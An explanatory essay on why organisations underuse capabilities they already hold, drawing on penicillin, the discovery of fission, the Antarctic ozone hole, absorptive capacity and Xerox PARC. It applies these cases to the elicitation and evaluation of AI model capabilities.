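# Why organisations underuse transformative capabilities they already possess, and what it implies for AI

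## What does it mean to have a capability and not use it?

Organisations sometimes possess a technology, method or research result of great value and make little use of it. Historians and economists have described such cases in companies, hospitals and armed forces, some lasting decades. The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the governments that buy and oversee them, may also hold capabilities that they have not recognised, or have recognised and kept to themselves. Penicillin, the first antibiotic in general use, is a good first case because several of the people involved left accounts of what they knew and when.

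### Penicillin, 1928 to 1941

In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, noticed that a mould had contaminated one of his culture plates and that nearby colonies of staphylococci, bacteria that infect wounds, were dissolving. He grew the mould in broth and called the filtered broth penicillin. In *On the Antibacterial Action of Cultures of a Penicillium*, Fleming (1929) reported that a good sample stopped staphylococci and streptococci from growing even when diluted 1 in 800. He had injected the broth into a healthy rabbit and a healthy mouse without ill effect, and he suggested that it might serve as an antiseptic for infected areas.

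The paper's full title named another use, the isolation of *B. influenzae*, which many then thought caused influenza. Penicillin does not affect this bacillus but suppresses the more common bacteria that overgrow it in a throat swab. A few drops on half of a culture plate made the bacillus far easier to find. In swabs from 25 nurses, Fleming and a colleague several times found it on the treated half but not on the untreated half. This use did not require purified penicillin, and it became the mould's regular use at St Mary's. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) recalled a few trials on patients that gave "favourable results but nothing miraculous". He also recalled a failed attempt to concentrate the active substance, explaining that "We were bacteriologists - not chemists".

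Cecil Paine, a hospital pathologist in Sheffield who had been Fleming's student, got further with patients. He treated eight of them with crude penicillin broth in 1930 and 1931. In *C.G. Paine and the Earliest Surviving Clinical Records of Penicillin Therapy*, Wainwright and Swan (1986) traced the ward notes of two, both babies with infected eyes. One had spent three months in hospital without being cured, but the notes record both eyes as clean a week after penicillin treatment began. Paine recalled that four of his five eye patients recovered, but none of his three patients with sycosis barbae, an infection of the beard. He then changed jobs and never published the results. He did tell Howard Florey, who arrived in Sheffield as professor of pathology in 1932, but by Paine's account Florey took no obvious notice.

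In 1935 Florey moved to the Sir William Dunn School of Pathology at Oxford, which already had Fleming's mould. His predecessor had asked for a sample to check it for bacteriophages (viruses that attack bacteria) and had found none, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin*. In 1938 Ernst Chain, a biochemist Florey had hired, came across the 1929 paper, and the two decided to study the substance. The University of Oxford's case study *Penicillin and the Antibiotic Revolution* reports that they raised £25 from Britain's Medical Research Council and £1,500 for a year from the Rockefeller Foundation in New York. Norman Heatley, a young biochemist on the team, worked out how to extract the active substance in a stable form. In May 1940 the team showed that it protected infected mice, and in 1941 they began to treat patients. They grew the mould in biscuit tins and hospital bedpans, and were always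 short of the drug.

### Five points at which use can fail

A capability can go unused because nobody notices it, or because people notice it but do not believe that it is real or that it matters. The organisation may also lack the skill, equipment or money to apply it, have too little to gain from applying it, or deliberately hold it back. These causes have different remedies, so it matters which of them kept penicillin from being used.

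Failure to notice a capability explains little about why it goes unused. Fleming noticed what had happened on the penicillin plate and published his findings, although others in his department overlooked it. Blake's *The Penicillin Myth* quotes one of them, Ronald Hare, admitting that he and his colleagues "merely glanced at" the plate and forgot it.

Disbelief did more damage. Hardly anyone considered that a substance like the broth could cure an infection inside the body, though nobody disputed that the broth killed bacteria on a plate. Doctors around 1930 had antiseptics for surfaces and arsenic compounds to inject against syphilis but, as Wainwright and Swan point out, nothing to inject against the common infections. Bacteriologists saw one microbe inhibit another nearly every week, and Fleming thought that this familiarity had "hindered rather than helped" the study of antibiotics. Opinion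 shifted only after 1935, when the German company Bayer released Prontosil, the first sulphonamide drug, which did work inside the body.

Inability was an equally real obstacle to using penicillin. The broth lost most of its power within two weeks at room temperature. Fleming put two assistants to work on purifying it, only one of whom knew any biochemistry. According to a letter to Times Higher Education from a former colleague of Fleming's, they obtained a partly purified extract before both left in 1929. It is unclear whether anyone could have finished the job then. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Florey (1945) recalled the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi remarking in 1929 that existing methods could extract any natural substance, provided there was a quick test for it, which Fleming had. But the biochemist Harold Raistrick tried to purify penicillin in 1933 and did not fully succeed,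 and a specialist's failure at the actual task is probably stronger evidence than a general remark. In 1940 the obstacle was production, because the Oxford team could purify the drug but could not make enough of it.

Paine comes closest to being someone who had penicillin but for whom it was not worth using. He took a new post working on puerperal fever, an infection that follows childbirth, and built his career on that. No company had an older product to protect. Deliberate withholding played no part, since Fleming sent the mould to laboratories across Europe and America.

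The remaining explanations for the years from 1929 until about 1938 are disbelief and inability, which reinforced each other. Few people tried hard to purify the substance because nobody expected it to yield a drug, and the weak, unstable broth gave results too uneven to change their minds.

### A definition of underuse that can be tested

An organisation underuses a capability when it uses it much less than was worthwhile given what it knew, or could easily have found out, at the time. The capability's later success is not enough to show underuse. We now know what penicillin became, which makes it easy to blame everyone who passed it over. Applying the definition means establishing what people knew, what a trial would have required, and what a reasonable decision-maker would have done given both.

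Fleming never tried penicillin in the mouse protection test, in which the experimenter infects mice and sees whether a treatment saves them. The test dates from 1911 and was routine by 1927, according to AnimalResearch.info's *Penicillin protects mice against infection*. Fleming had mice, bacteria and broth, and his figures were encouraging. He gave a healthy 20-gram mouse half a cubic centimetre of broth, about 1 part in 40 of its weight, which is 20 times the concentration that stopped staphylococci in culture. The true level in the animal would have been lower, since the kidneys clear penicillin quickly, but there was some margin. Wainwright and Swan report Chain's explanation that Fleming simply did not think of the experiment.

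In his defence, his own measurements had placed penicillin among the slow antiseptics. Even at 30 or 40 times the strength that prevented growth, it took more than four and a half hours to kill staphylococci completely, so a bacteriologist of 1929 could reasonably have expected the mice to die. Still, the test would have taken only a few mice and a few days, and the possible gain was very large, so omitting it counts as underuse on the definition above. This criticism covers only the missing test. A good result in mice would not have purified the drug, and no one knows how much sooner patients would have benefited. Crude broth could do more than its early users supposed. In 1943 two doctors cured a woman who was dying of septicaemia (bacterial infection of the blood) by injecting her with it, but they already knew that penicillin worked.

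By the same definition, St Mary's did not underuse penicillin by failing to supply it to every ward in 1929, because the hospital could not have done so and finding out how would have taken a lot of work. It had the mould, the test for potency and the patients, but not the capability, which also required a method of extraction and people who could devise one. Florey made this the theme of his lecture. Bacteriologists had been demonstrating antagonism between microbes since the 1880s and had often suggested that medicine might exploit it, but almost nothing followed until chemists and biologists worked on the same substance together. Bacteriologists had known since 1907 that *Bacillus subtilis* produces an antibiotic, but the drug bacitracin came out of a strain of it only in the 1940s.

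A latent capability is something an organisation or AI model can do with what it already has, but has not yet been shown to do. In 1929, St Mary's very likely had the latent capability to protect an infected mouse with crude broth, but it could not have treated septicaemia routinely. A withheld capability is one that its owner knows about but deliberately does not use, release or disclose, such as a secret weapon.

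### What an AI model can do and what it has shown

In AI, the capability usually belongs to a model, which is a very large set of numbers, adjusted by training on data, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A frontier developer is a company that trains models among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies also use their models in their own work, before or instead of releasing them, which is called internal deployment. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act, so that it can run a program, read the error message and try again. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through better prompts (the instructions it receives), tools, more computation or further training.

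A developer does not build a model's abilities in one at a time. Training produces a great many together, and the developer learns afterwards, by testing, what they are. A company can therefore own a model outright, with every part in its possession, and still be unsure what it has. (Whether anyone then puts the known abilities to work is a separate matter, which goes by the name of capability overhang.)

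In this situation, it makes sense to say that a model has a capability if it would reliably do a task when it tried to. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed a similar account in 2024. "Tried" here means that the model's processing is directed at succeeding in the task, whether or not the model wants anything. The processing isn't directed that way when the prompt leaves the task unclear or when training has taught the model to refuse. A test records what the model did under one set of conditions, so it can miss a capability that the model would show under conditions the tester never set up.

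Those conditions include the model's settings, the tools available to it, the wording of the prompt and the budget of text or queries that the tester allows (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*). Even a single failed question has several possible causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) mentions ambiguous wording, randomness in the model's output, and a scoring program that misreads a correct answer. It therefore treats capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar questions.

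To call a model reliable at a task, we have to specify how often it must succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the probability that a model solves a given task within a fixed computing budget. Success is practically impossible below a very low threshold, and the model has the capability above a higher one. Tests are most misleading for the tasks in between, which the model solves occasionally. If a model solves a task in 30% of attempts, five independent attempts will all fail with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If it solves the task in 1% of attempts, a hundred independent attempts will all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A tester could easily report a model with the 1% success rate as incapable, even though a user who could make a thousand attempts and recognise a correct answer would almost certainly get one.

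More attempts help only when a model fails by chance. If it lacks a tool it needs, every attempt fails for the same reason. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) therefore also requires performance to stay above a baseline across many questions and many phrasings of the prompt before it counts a capability as present. It calls a capability latent if prompting, or steering the model's internal activity, can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. This distinction is hard to draw because a short course of training may either teach a model something new or bring out what was already there, and a better score afterwards does not show which happened.

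The same difficulty arose with penicillin. Paine's three failures with sycosis barbae looked like evidence that the broth could not treat that infection. He suspected that the bacteria were resistant or that the broth was too weak. In 1945 M. A. Cooke, at Bradford Royal Infirmary, reported the results of spraying crude penicillin extract on patients with the same infection every day for six weeks. Twelve of the fourteen were eventually free of the infection, and the other two had improved. The difference between Paine's result and Cooke's resembles what AI testers call an elicitation gap, the difference between what a model did in a test and what the same model does when testers use better methods to draw out its abilities.

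A genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that the tester's method and effort did not bring the ability out. More testing can't remove this uncertainty altogether, so a tester who reports that a capability is absent should also report how hard they looked for it. This effort matters most in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could carry out severe harm, such as a cyberattack, or give serious help with it, because people who later misuse the model may spend far longer on it than the tester did.

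## Why do discoverers disbelieve or overlook their own results?

Bacteriologists doubted that penicillin could cure an infection, but they accepted what Fleming had seen on his plates. In other cases scientists have doubted or misread their own observations. From 1934 to 1938 physicists and chemists in Rome, Paris and Berlin repeatedly split uranium atoms without realising it. In 1984 NASA scientists spent months checking satellite readings of a hole in the ozone layer because the readings looked like an instrument fault.

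### Nuclear fission, 1934 to 1939

In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding uranium with neutrons. Uranium has 92 protons in its nucleus and was then the heaviest known element. Nuclei of other elements often absorbed a neutron and then underwent beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton. In uranium, this ought to produce a new element with 93 protons.

The bombarded uranium showed at least five half-lives (the time half of a radioactive substance takes to decay), which suggested a mixture of radioactive substances. In *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92*, Fermi (1934) described trying to identify the one with a half-life of 13 minutes. He added a manganese salt to the dissolved uranium and made the manganese settle out as a solid. The 13-minute substance settled out with it, while uranium and the other heavy elements he tried, down to lead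 (element 82), stayed in solution. He suggested that the substance might be an element beyond uranium, but thought it premature to settle on a definite explanation of the decays.

In fact, his solution contained fragments of split uranium. He stopped at lead because nobody had seen a nucleus throw out anything heavier than an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons), and theory seemed to explain why. According to George Gamow's theory of 1928, a charged fragment has to get through an electrical barrier around the nucleus, and its chance of getting through falls steeply as its charge rises. In *On the belated discovery of fission* (2015), the physicist Michael Pearson writes that, by this theory, uranium hit by slow neutrons should split in half 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as often as it emits an alpha particle.

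Chemists wrongly expected element 93 to resemble rhenium. One of the fission fragments was technetium (element 43), which nobody had yet isolated. It does resemble rhenium, so it was easy to mistake for element 93. In *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission*, Emilio Segrè (1989), who had worked in Fermi's group, reported that an Italian researcher had since repeated the group's procedure and separated technetium.

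Ida Noddack, a German chemist who had helped to discover rhenium, objected within months in a paper translated into Portuguese in *Fissão nuclear e transurânicos em nove traduções* (Cordeiro, Ferreira and Soares, 2025). She dissolved small amounts of nearly every stable element in nitric acid and repeated Fermi's manganese step. Titanium, tungsten, platinum and several others precipitated almost completely, as did polonium, which Fermi had not tried, so the step proved little. Noddack wrote that Fermi should have compared his substance with all the known elements, because a heavy nucleus struck by a neutron might break into several large pieces.

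The groups in Rome, Paris and Berlin all knew of her paper, but none of them tested the idea. Her standing may be part of the reason. She and her husband had claimed the discovery of element 43 in the 1920s and never produced further evidence, and many colleagues disliked her or believed she was a Nazi. But the couple received four nominations for the Nobel Prize in Chemistry between 1932 and 1937. Cordeiro and colleagues think a better explanation is that her suggestion made no sense under the physics of the time. The response of Fermi's group supports this explanation. They addressed her point about polonium but ignored her point about fragments, and low standing alone would not explain why they treated two points from the same paper differently.

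Noddack did not test the idea either, although a test was feasible. Fragments flying apart at high energy would cause large electrical pulses in an ionisation chamber, a gas-filled detector of charged particles. Fermi's group put bombarded uranium in front of one to look for alpha particles. They covered the uranium with thin aluminium foil to block the alpha particles it gives off naturally, but the foil also blocked the fragments. Segrè had heard that a Swiss group saw the large pulses and blamed the detector, and he was not sure that Fermi's group would have understood such pulses if it had seen them.

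By 1937 Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had counted at least nine half-lives and assigned six of them to elements beyond uranium. Strassmann had reported signs of barium (element 56) in 1936, but by Pearson's account Meitner told him to leave such matters to physicists and throw the results away. In Paris in 1938, Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savitch found a substance that behaved almost exactly like lanthanum (element 57), but they did not recognise that it was lanthanum.

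Late in 1938 Hahn and Strassmann found substances that settled out with barium and took them for radium (88), which is chemically very similar. Meitner, who had fled Germany that July, did not believe it. Her biographer Ruth Lewin Sime credits her with urgently asking for a more thorough test (*Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*, letter to Physics Today, 2015). Hahn and Strassmann described the test that settled the matter in *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation* (1939). They mixed one of the substances with a known form of radium, added barium bromide, and let crystals form in stages. The known radium became concentrated in some of the crystals, as it always does, while the new substance stayed evenly spread through the barium.

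The chemical conclusion was that the substance was barium. Yet as "nuclear chemists" they wrote that they "cannot bring ourselves yet to take such a drastic step", and they allowed for a series of coincidences. In a recollection published by AIP, the American Institute of Physics, Hahn said that physicists had ruled barium out and that chemists did not dare to contradict them. (Juniors' deference to seniors had also slowed reform in naval gunnery.)

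Hahn had written to Meitner about the result before publishing it, and she discussed it over Christmas with her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch. In *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (1939), Meitner and Frisch compared the nucleus to a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds the drop together, but the electrical charge of the protons weakens that tension and would cancel it at an atomic number of about 100. Uranium is close to that limit, so absorbing a neutron can set the drop moving violently enough to divide. The two halves then repel each other with an energy of about 200 million electronvolts, far more than an alpha particle carries. Because the whole nucleus changes shape, no fragment has to tunnel through Gamow's barrier, so his calculation did not apply.

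Frisch then put uranium in an ionisation chamber without the foil. He counted about 15 large pulses a minute with a neutron source nearby, and none in several hours of checks when he removed either the source or the uranium (Frisch, 1939, *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment*). He submitted this result and the joint paper on 16 January 1939, less than three weeks after he and Meitner began discussing the problem. Pearson judged that the experiment would have been no harder in 1935.

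### The Antarctic ozone hole

The ozone layer absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably, and suggested that chlorine was responsible. They used instruments on the ground. NASA had been measuring ozone from its Nimbus-7 satellite since 1978, so people asked how NASA had missed the loss.

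Richard McPeters of NASA wrote that the agency's software flagged suspect ozone readings but never deleted them. He was replying to the statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim, who was trying to trace the usual explanation for why NASA overlooked the Antarctic ozone hole, that its computers threw the low readings away. McPeters attributed that error to a colleague's remark in a television interview, and Pukelsheim published the reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, says the scientists instructed the computer to ignore anything outside the expected range and found the low values only after the British had published.

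NASA's program estimated total ozone by comparing the satellite's measurements with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, covering totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units (100 units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at the Earth's surface). It could not reliably handle values far outside that range, so it flagged anything below 180. Nobody had reported a reliable reading that low before 1983. Such readings were also suspect on theoretical grounds. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recall that scientists expected total ozone to fall by only about 1% a decade, with the clearest losses some 40 kilometres up.

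Processing ran about nine months late, so the NASA team reached the data for October 1983 in mid-1984. They noticed the jump in flags within hours, ruled out a fault in the satellite, and looked for a measurement from the ground. The only one available, from the South Pole station, showed a normal 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The station's figure was wrong because its staff had taken the readings at the wrong wavelengths. Better data from the station in October 1984 agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August, but Farman's paper came out first.

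McPeters and his co-author were defending their own work, and Farman remembered events differently. A reader's comment under *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, an article by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017), quotes Farman as saying that the program had flagged about 70% of that October's data and nobody was looking. But Schmidt obtained the conference summary, which supports NASA's main claim that the team had recognised the low values before the British published.

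The British scientists also doubted their results, but they had a better way to settle those doubts. In an interview, AIP's *Jon Shanklin* (1999), Shanklin described taking a new instrument to their Halley station in the southern summer of 1981–82 and running it beside the old one for two weeks. The two agreed, so a worn instrument was unlikely to explain the falling values. In October 1983 he wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites could confirm readings of around 200 units. His letter went to a centre in Virginia that did not run the satellite instruments, and there is no record that anyone there passed it on. NASA, in turn, needed ground measurements like Halley's to check its satellite data, but Halley did not send its data to the international archive where NASA looked for them.

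This delay was short, and Schmidt thinks someone else would soon have reported the hole anyway. Like Fermi's foil, the flag screened out what past experience suggested was unwanted. But unlike the foil, which left no trace of what it had stopped, the flag kept the readings and counted them, so a sudden rise in the count was a warning.

### When disbelief is rational

Disbelieving a surprising result can be reasonable. Suppose a scientist initially gives a claim a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is odds of 1 to 999. An experiment then produces a result that is 50 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 50, to 50 to 999, which is a probability of about 4.8%. The scientist should still think the claim is probably false, and will be wrong about one time in 21.

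If a second, independent test of the same strength is also positive, the odds become 2,500 to 999 and the probability rises to about 71%. A third such result raises it to about 99%. If the second test is negative instead, the probability falls from 4.8% to about 0.25%, assuming the test detects a real effect 95% of the time and gives a false alarm 1.9% of the time (one pair of rates that gives a ratio of 50).

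The multiplication is valid only if the tests do not share a source of error. A faulty check can also mislead as badly as a faulty experiment. The South Pole reading led NASA's scientists away from the correct conclusion, though it was reasonable to trust it given how reliable the station had been.

A strong theory does most harm when people treat the probability calculated within it as the probability that the event will happen. A physicist who took 10⁻⁴⁵³ as the prior odds of fission could never have changed his mind, since no chemical test is anywhere near reliable enough to overcome such odds. But that figure was calculated on the assumption that a fragment leaves the nucleus while the rest of it stays passive. If there was even a 1 in 100 chance that this assumption was wrong, and a 1 in 10 chance of fission if it was, the prior was 1 in 1,000.

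### Doubts that proved right

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos (very light particles that hardly interact with matter) sent from CERN, near Geneva, had reached its detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Most physicists did not believe it. Relativity had passed a century of tests, and neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had reached Earth within hours of its light after travelling for some 168,000 years. At the speed OPERA measured, the supernova neutrinos would have arrived about four years before the light, although they had much less energy than OPERA's.

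The OPERA team had searched for an error for months and asked others to look for one. In the autumn it repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and got the same answer. This ruled out a mistake in matching arrivals to long pulses, but the second run used the same timing system, which contained the fault. A badly connected optical fibre delayed the time signal to the detector's clock and so made the neutrinos seem early. It took six months to show that the doubters were right. In March 2012 ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory with its own timing equipment, found that neutrinos from CERN arrived when light would have.

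In the same 1934 article, Noddack also rightly doubted the engineer Odolen Koblic's claim that he had extracted element 93 from water used to wash uranium ore. Newspapers around the world repeated the story. Koblic sent her two samples. Chemical analysis and X-ray spectra showed tungsten, vanadium and other known elements but no element 93, and he withdrew the claim.

The sceptics' doubt was useful in these cases because someone ran a test that could have proved them wrong, even though they were not always better judges of what was possible than the physicists who had ignored Noddack. In 1936 Meitner dismissed Strassmann's barium, and nobody pursued the evidence. In 1938 she doubted Hahn's radium just as firmly but asked for another experiment, and within weeks they had discovered fission. Hahn and Strassmann's hesitation in print did little harm, because they published the measurements anyway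 and Frisch could check the idea at once.

Nobody can test every unlikely claim, so the cost of the test matters. If a claim has a 4.8% probability of being true, a test that detects a real effect 95% of the time has about a 4.5% chance of confirming a true discovery. Ignoring losses from false alarms, the test is worth running if the discovery would be worth more than about 22 times the cost of the test. Frisch's experiment, which took days with ordinary laboratory equipment, easily meets that standard, as does the mouse test that Fleming never tried. AI developers surprised by their own models can make the same calculation, provided that the second test does not repeat the first one's mistake.

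## Why could companies not use what their own laboratories had built?

A company can own a technology, believe that it works and still fail to make a good product from it. In the mid-1950s engineers at RCA, a leading American maker of radios, built a prototype of a portable transistor radio. RCA knew how to make every part of it, but saw little reason to pursue what looked like an inferior product. Sony, then a small company, licensed RCA's technology and entered the American market with such radios. As Henderson and Clark (1990) recount in *Architectural Innovation*, RCA had great difficulty matching Sony's radios even after they had clearly succeeded.

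### Absorptive capacity

Economists used to assume that once knowledge becomes public, anyone can use it at almost no cost. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that a company needs research of its own to learn from other people's. They called this ability absorptive capacity, meaning the ability to recognise the value of new knowledge, take it in and apply it. Their model gives a company's technical knowledge as

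z = M + γ(θΣM_other + T)

Here z is the knowledge the company can use, and M is its own research and development (R&D). ΣM_other is the R&D of all its competitors, and θ is the share of it that leaks out. T is knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities. γ is absorptive capacity, the share of T and the leaked R&D that the company can use, and it rises with M. Both θ and γ lie between 0 and 1.

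Suppose a company does 10 units of research, its competitors do 100, half of theirs leaks out, and universities supply another 50. The outside knowledge comes to 0.5 × 100 + 50 = 100 units. If the company can use a tenth of it (γ = 0.1), it ends up with 10 + 10 = 20 units. If it can use four-fifths (γ = 0.8), it has 10 + 80 = 90. Now suppose the company with 90 units halves its own research to save money, and γ falls to 0.1 as a result. Its knowledge drops to 5 + 10 = 15 units. Of the 75 units it loses, 5 are research it no longer does and 70 are other people's results it can no longer use.

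Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, found two faults in the model. The model makes γ independent of how much competitors' research is available to absorb. It also implies that the harder outside knowledge is to learn, the more a company gains from doing extra research itself, which cannot be true when that knowledge is almost impossible to absorb.

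The formula counts M in full, as if the whole company could use whatever its laboratory discovered. But Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued in the text of *Absorptive Capacity* that a company's ability to use new knowledge also depends on how knowledge moves between departments. People learn most easily what is close to what they already know. For example, students who had learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did. A research group may therefore rely on a gatekeeper, someone who follows outside work and translates it for colleagues, but the colleagues also need some background to understand the translation.

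A company can't easily buy this ability, because much of it is knowledge of the company itself, such as its routines, its problems and who can help with what. Similarly, *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) warns that a company that has given up its own exploratory work may struggle to assess the technology it acquires. Experts for hire in the same city can make up for some of what is missing.

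Early neglect of a field can become permanent, which Cohen and Levinthal called lockout. A company that does no work in a field will not understand the early signs that it is becoming important, so the company sees no reason to start. If it notices later, catching up costs more because it has less to build on. Staying out may then be the sensible choice, even though entering early would have been worthwhile. Aghion and Jaravel apply the same reasoning to countries in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*. They argue that where absorptive capacity is very low, further advances elsewhere may not increase the incentive to build it.

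Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory on 1,719 business units belonging to 318 American companies, using R&D spending from 1975 to 1977 and a survey of R&D managers. They reasoned that basic science is harder for a company to absorb than applied science, because nobody has tailored it to the company's needs. Industries that draw on basic science should therefore spend more on their own research. Spending did rise with the relevance of the basic sciences, and it fell slightly with that of the applied sciences. This is fair evidence that companies do research partly to learn, but much weaker evidence about missed opportunities, because the study did not observe whether any company had failed to use a particular technology.

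In 2002 the management scholars Shaker Zahra and Gerard George divided absorptive capacity into two parts. Potential capacity covers acquiring and understanding knowledge, while realised capacity covers combining it with what the company already does and putting it to use. A company with a brilliant laboratory and an indifferent sales division has plenty of potential capacity but little realised capacity. Zahra and George expected the gap to be smaller where people from different departments regularly work together.

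### Familiar parts, unfamiliar connections

RCA knew about transistors and speakers. To explain cases like this, Henderson and Clark distinguish knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they work together, which they call architectural knowledge. For example, a company that makes large ceiling fans knows about motors and blades. A portable fan needs both, but its motor sits in the room beside the blade, so size, weight and airflow affect one another in new ways.

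Once an industry settles on a standard design, companies stop thinking about how the parts fit together and organise their teams around that design. For example, the motor group meets the blade group every week because those parts affect each other. Engineers learn which information they can ignore and which fixes usually work. These habits save a great deal of time until the connections between the parts change, and then they lead engineers to focus on the wrong problems.

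Henderson and Clark tested the idea on makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers by shining light through a mask. They collected cost and sales data for every development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The basic components hardly changed, but their arrangement changed four times. The table shows how the best-selling company in each generation of aligner fared in the next, measured by share of total sales up to 1986.

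| Generation | Best-selling company | Its share | Its share of the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt | 44% | None listed |
| Proximity aligner | Canon | 67% | 21% |
| Scanning projection aligner | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | 10% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA | 55% | 12% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon | 70% | – |

The succession was less orderly than it appears in the table. Perkin-Elmer released its scanner in 1974, several years before Canon's proximity aligner came into wide use, so Canon was not yet an established leader when scanners arrived.

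This process happened inside Kasper Instruments, which in 1973 supplied about half the market for contact aligners. These machines press the mask against the wafer, which can damage both. That year Kasper added a proximity setting, which holds the mask slightly above the wafer. With this setting, the quality of the printed pattern depends on how precisely the mechanism sets the gap. Precision hardly matters in a contact aligner, where the mechanism only has to separate the mask and wafer while the operator lines them up. But Kasper made only small changes to its existing mechanism before selling the aligner with the new setting.

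When customers complained about poor alignment, Kasper blamed errors in the customers' processing, which had been the usual cause with contact aligners. When Canon brought out a proximity aligner with a redesigned gap mechanism, a Kasper team examined it and judged it "merely a copy" of Kasper's machine. Kasper left the industry in 1981, partly because of this misjudgement and partly because of other troubles, including several changes of top management. GCA later made the same mistake when it dismissed Nikon's stepper as a copy of its own. GCA had organised its engineers by component, and few were responsible for the interactions between components that Nikon had improved.

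### What experience discourages

Kasper had been improving its contact aligners quickly, reducing the smallest feature they could print from fifteen microns (thousandths of a millimetre) in 1968 to five in 1973. Such success can produce what Barbara Levitt and James March in 1988 called a competency trap. An organisation does well with an inferior method, so it practises that method more and never gets enough practice with a better one to find it rewarding.

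Suppose a team scores 80 with its usual method. A new method would score 60 at first and 100 after twenty projects. If the team always picks whichever method works better today, it will never complete twenty projects with the new one. Whether this is a mistake depends on how much work lies ahead, since a team with five projects left should keep the old method.

Working together for a long time may also cut a group off from outsiders. In 1982 Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen studied "not invented here", the tendency of a settled group to think it has nothing to learn from others. They compared 50 project groups in the R&D laboratory of one large American company. On one randomly chosen day each week for fifteen weeks, staff recorded whom they had talked to about work, and managers rated each group's performance. Performance increased with the members' average time together up to about a year and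 a half, then levelled off, and was clearly lower by about five years. The long-established groups also talked less with people outside the group.

Katz and Allen compared different groups at one time and did not follow any group as it aged. Some old groups may have done badly because the company had left them with stale projects. The study also did not record anyone rejecting a good idea. Cohen and Levinthal explain such rejections more charitably, suggesting that the idea is too far from what the group knows for anyone there to appreciate it.

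### Xerox and the Palo Alto Research Center

Xerox, which had made its fortune from office copiers, opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. From 1973 PARC's researchers built and used the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a screen that could display pictures as well as text. They connected Altos with Ethernet, a network they had invented for the purpose, and printed on laser printers. Their Bravo editor showed a document on screen as it would look on paper, and their Smalltalk programming system had overlapping windows. Xerox built well over a thousand Altos but kept most of them for its own use.

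In the late 1970s Xerox turned down a proposal to sell a version of the Alto and chose a simpler word processor from its division in Dallas. It brought PARC's ideas to market in 1981 in the Star workstation. One Star cost $16,595, and an office needed several, along with a network, a file server and a laser printer. The IBM PC, launched a few months later, started at about $1,600. It could do far less, but a single department or household could afford one, and other companies could write software for it.

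By then researchers were leaving PARC. Robert Metcalfe, one of Ethernet's inventors, co-founded the networking company 3Com in 1979. Charles Simonyi, who had worked on Bravo, went to Microsoft in 1981 and led the development of Word. John Warnock and Charles Geschke founded Adobe in 1982 after failing to persuade Xerox to release Interpress, their language for describing pages to a printer. Apple's engineers saw PARC's software in 1979 under a deal that let Xerox buy Apple shares, and Apple hired some of PARC's researchers.

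The business scholar Henry Chesbrough, partly in work with Richard Rosenbloom, traced 35 companies that took technology out of Xerox's laboratories. He attributed Xerox's choices to how it made money. Xerox had leased its first successful copier, the 914, for $95 a month, which included 2,000 copies, and charged about four cents for each further copy. Profit depended on how many pages customers copied, and a large sales force dealt directly with big offices. Managers came to judge new technology by whether it would fit this business. A fast laser printer fit because it produced enormous numbers of pages, but a cheap computer did not, because it would be sold through shops and people might read documents on it without printing them.

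Chesbrough's evidence also counts against the usual story that Xerox threw away several fortunes. Many of the 35 companies failed, and those that did best changed their plans after leaving Xerox. Adobe first meant to sell complete printing systems, but prospered by licensing its page-description language to printer makers. 3Com prospered by selling network cards for the IBM PC, which did not exist when Metcalfe left. Xerox could have kept the technology and the people and still not have built these businesses.

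Xerox's defenders reply that the laser printer alone repaid the cost of PARC many times over, a case Michael Hiltzik sets out in *Dealers of Lightning* (1999). Gary Starkweather began the work at Xerox's research laboratory near Rochester, New York, but his manager discouraged it, so he moved to PARC to continue. The resulting printer, the 9700, went on sale in 1977 and printed two pages a second. Xerox's laser printers eventually brought in billions of dollars.

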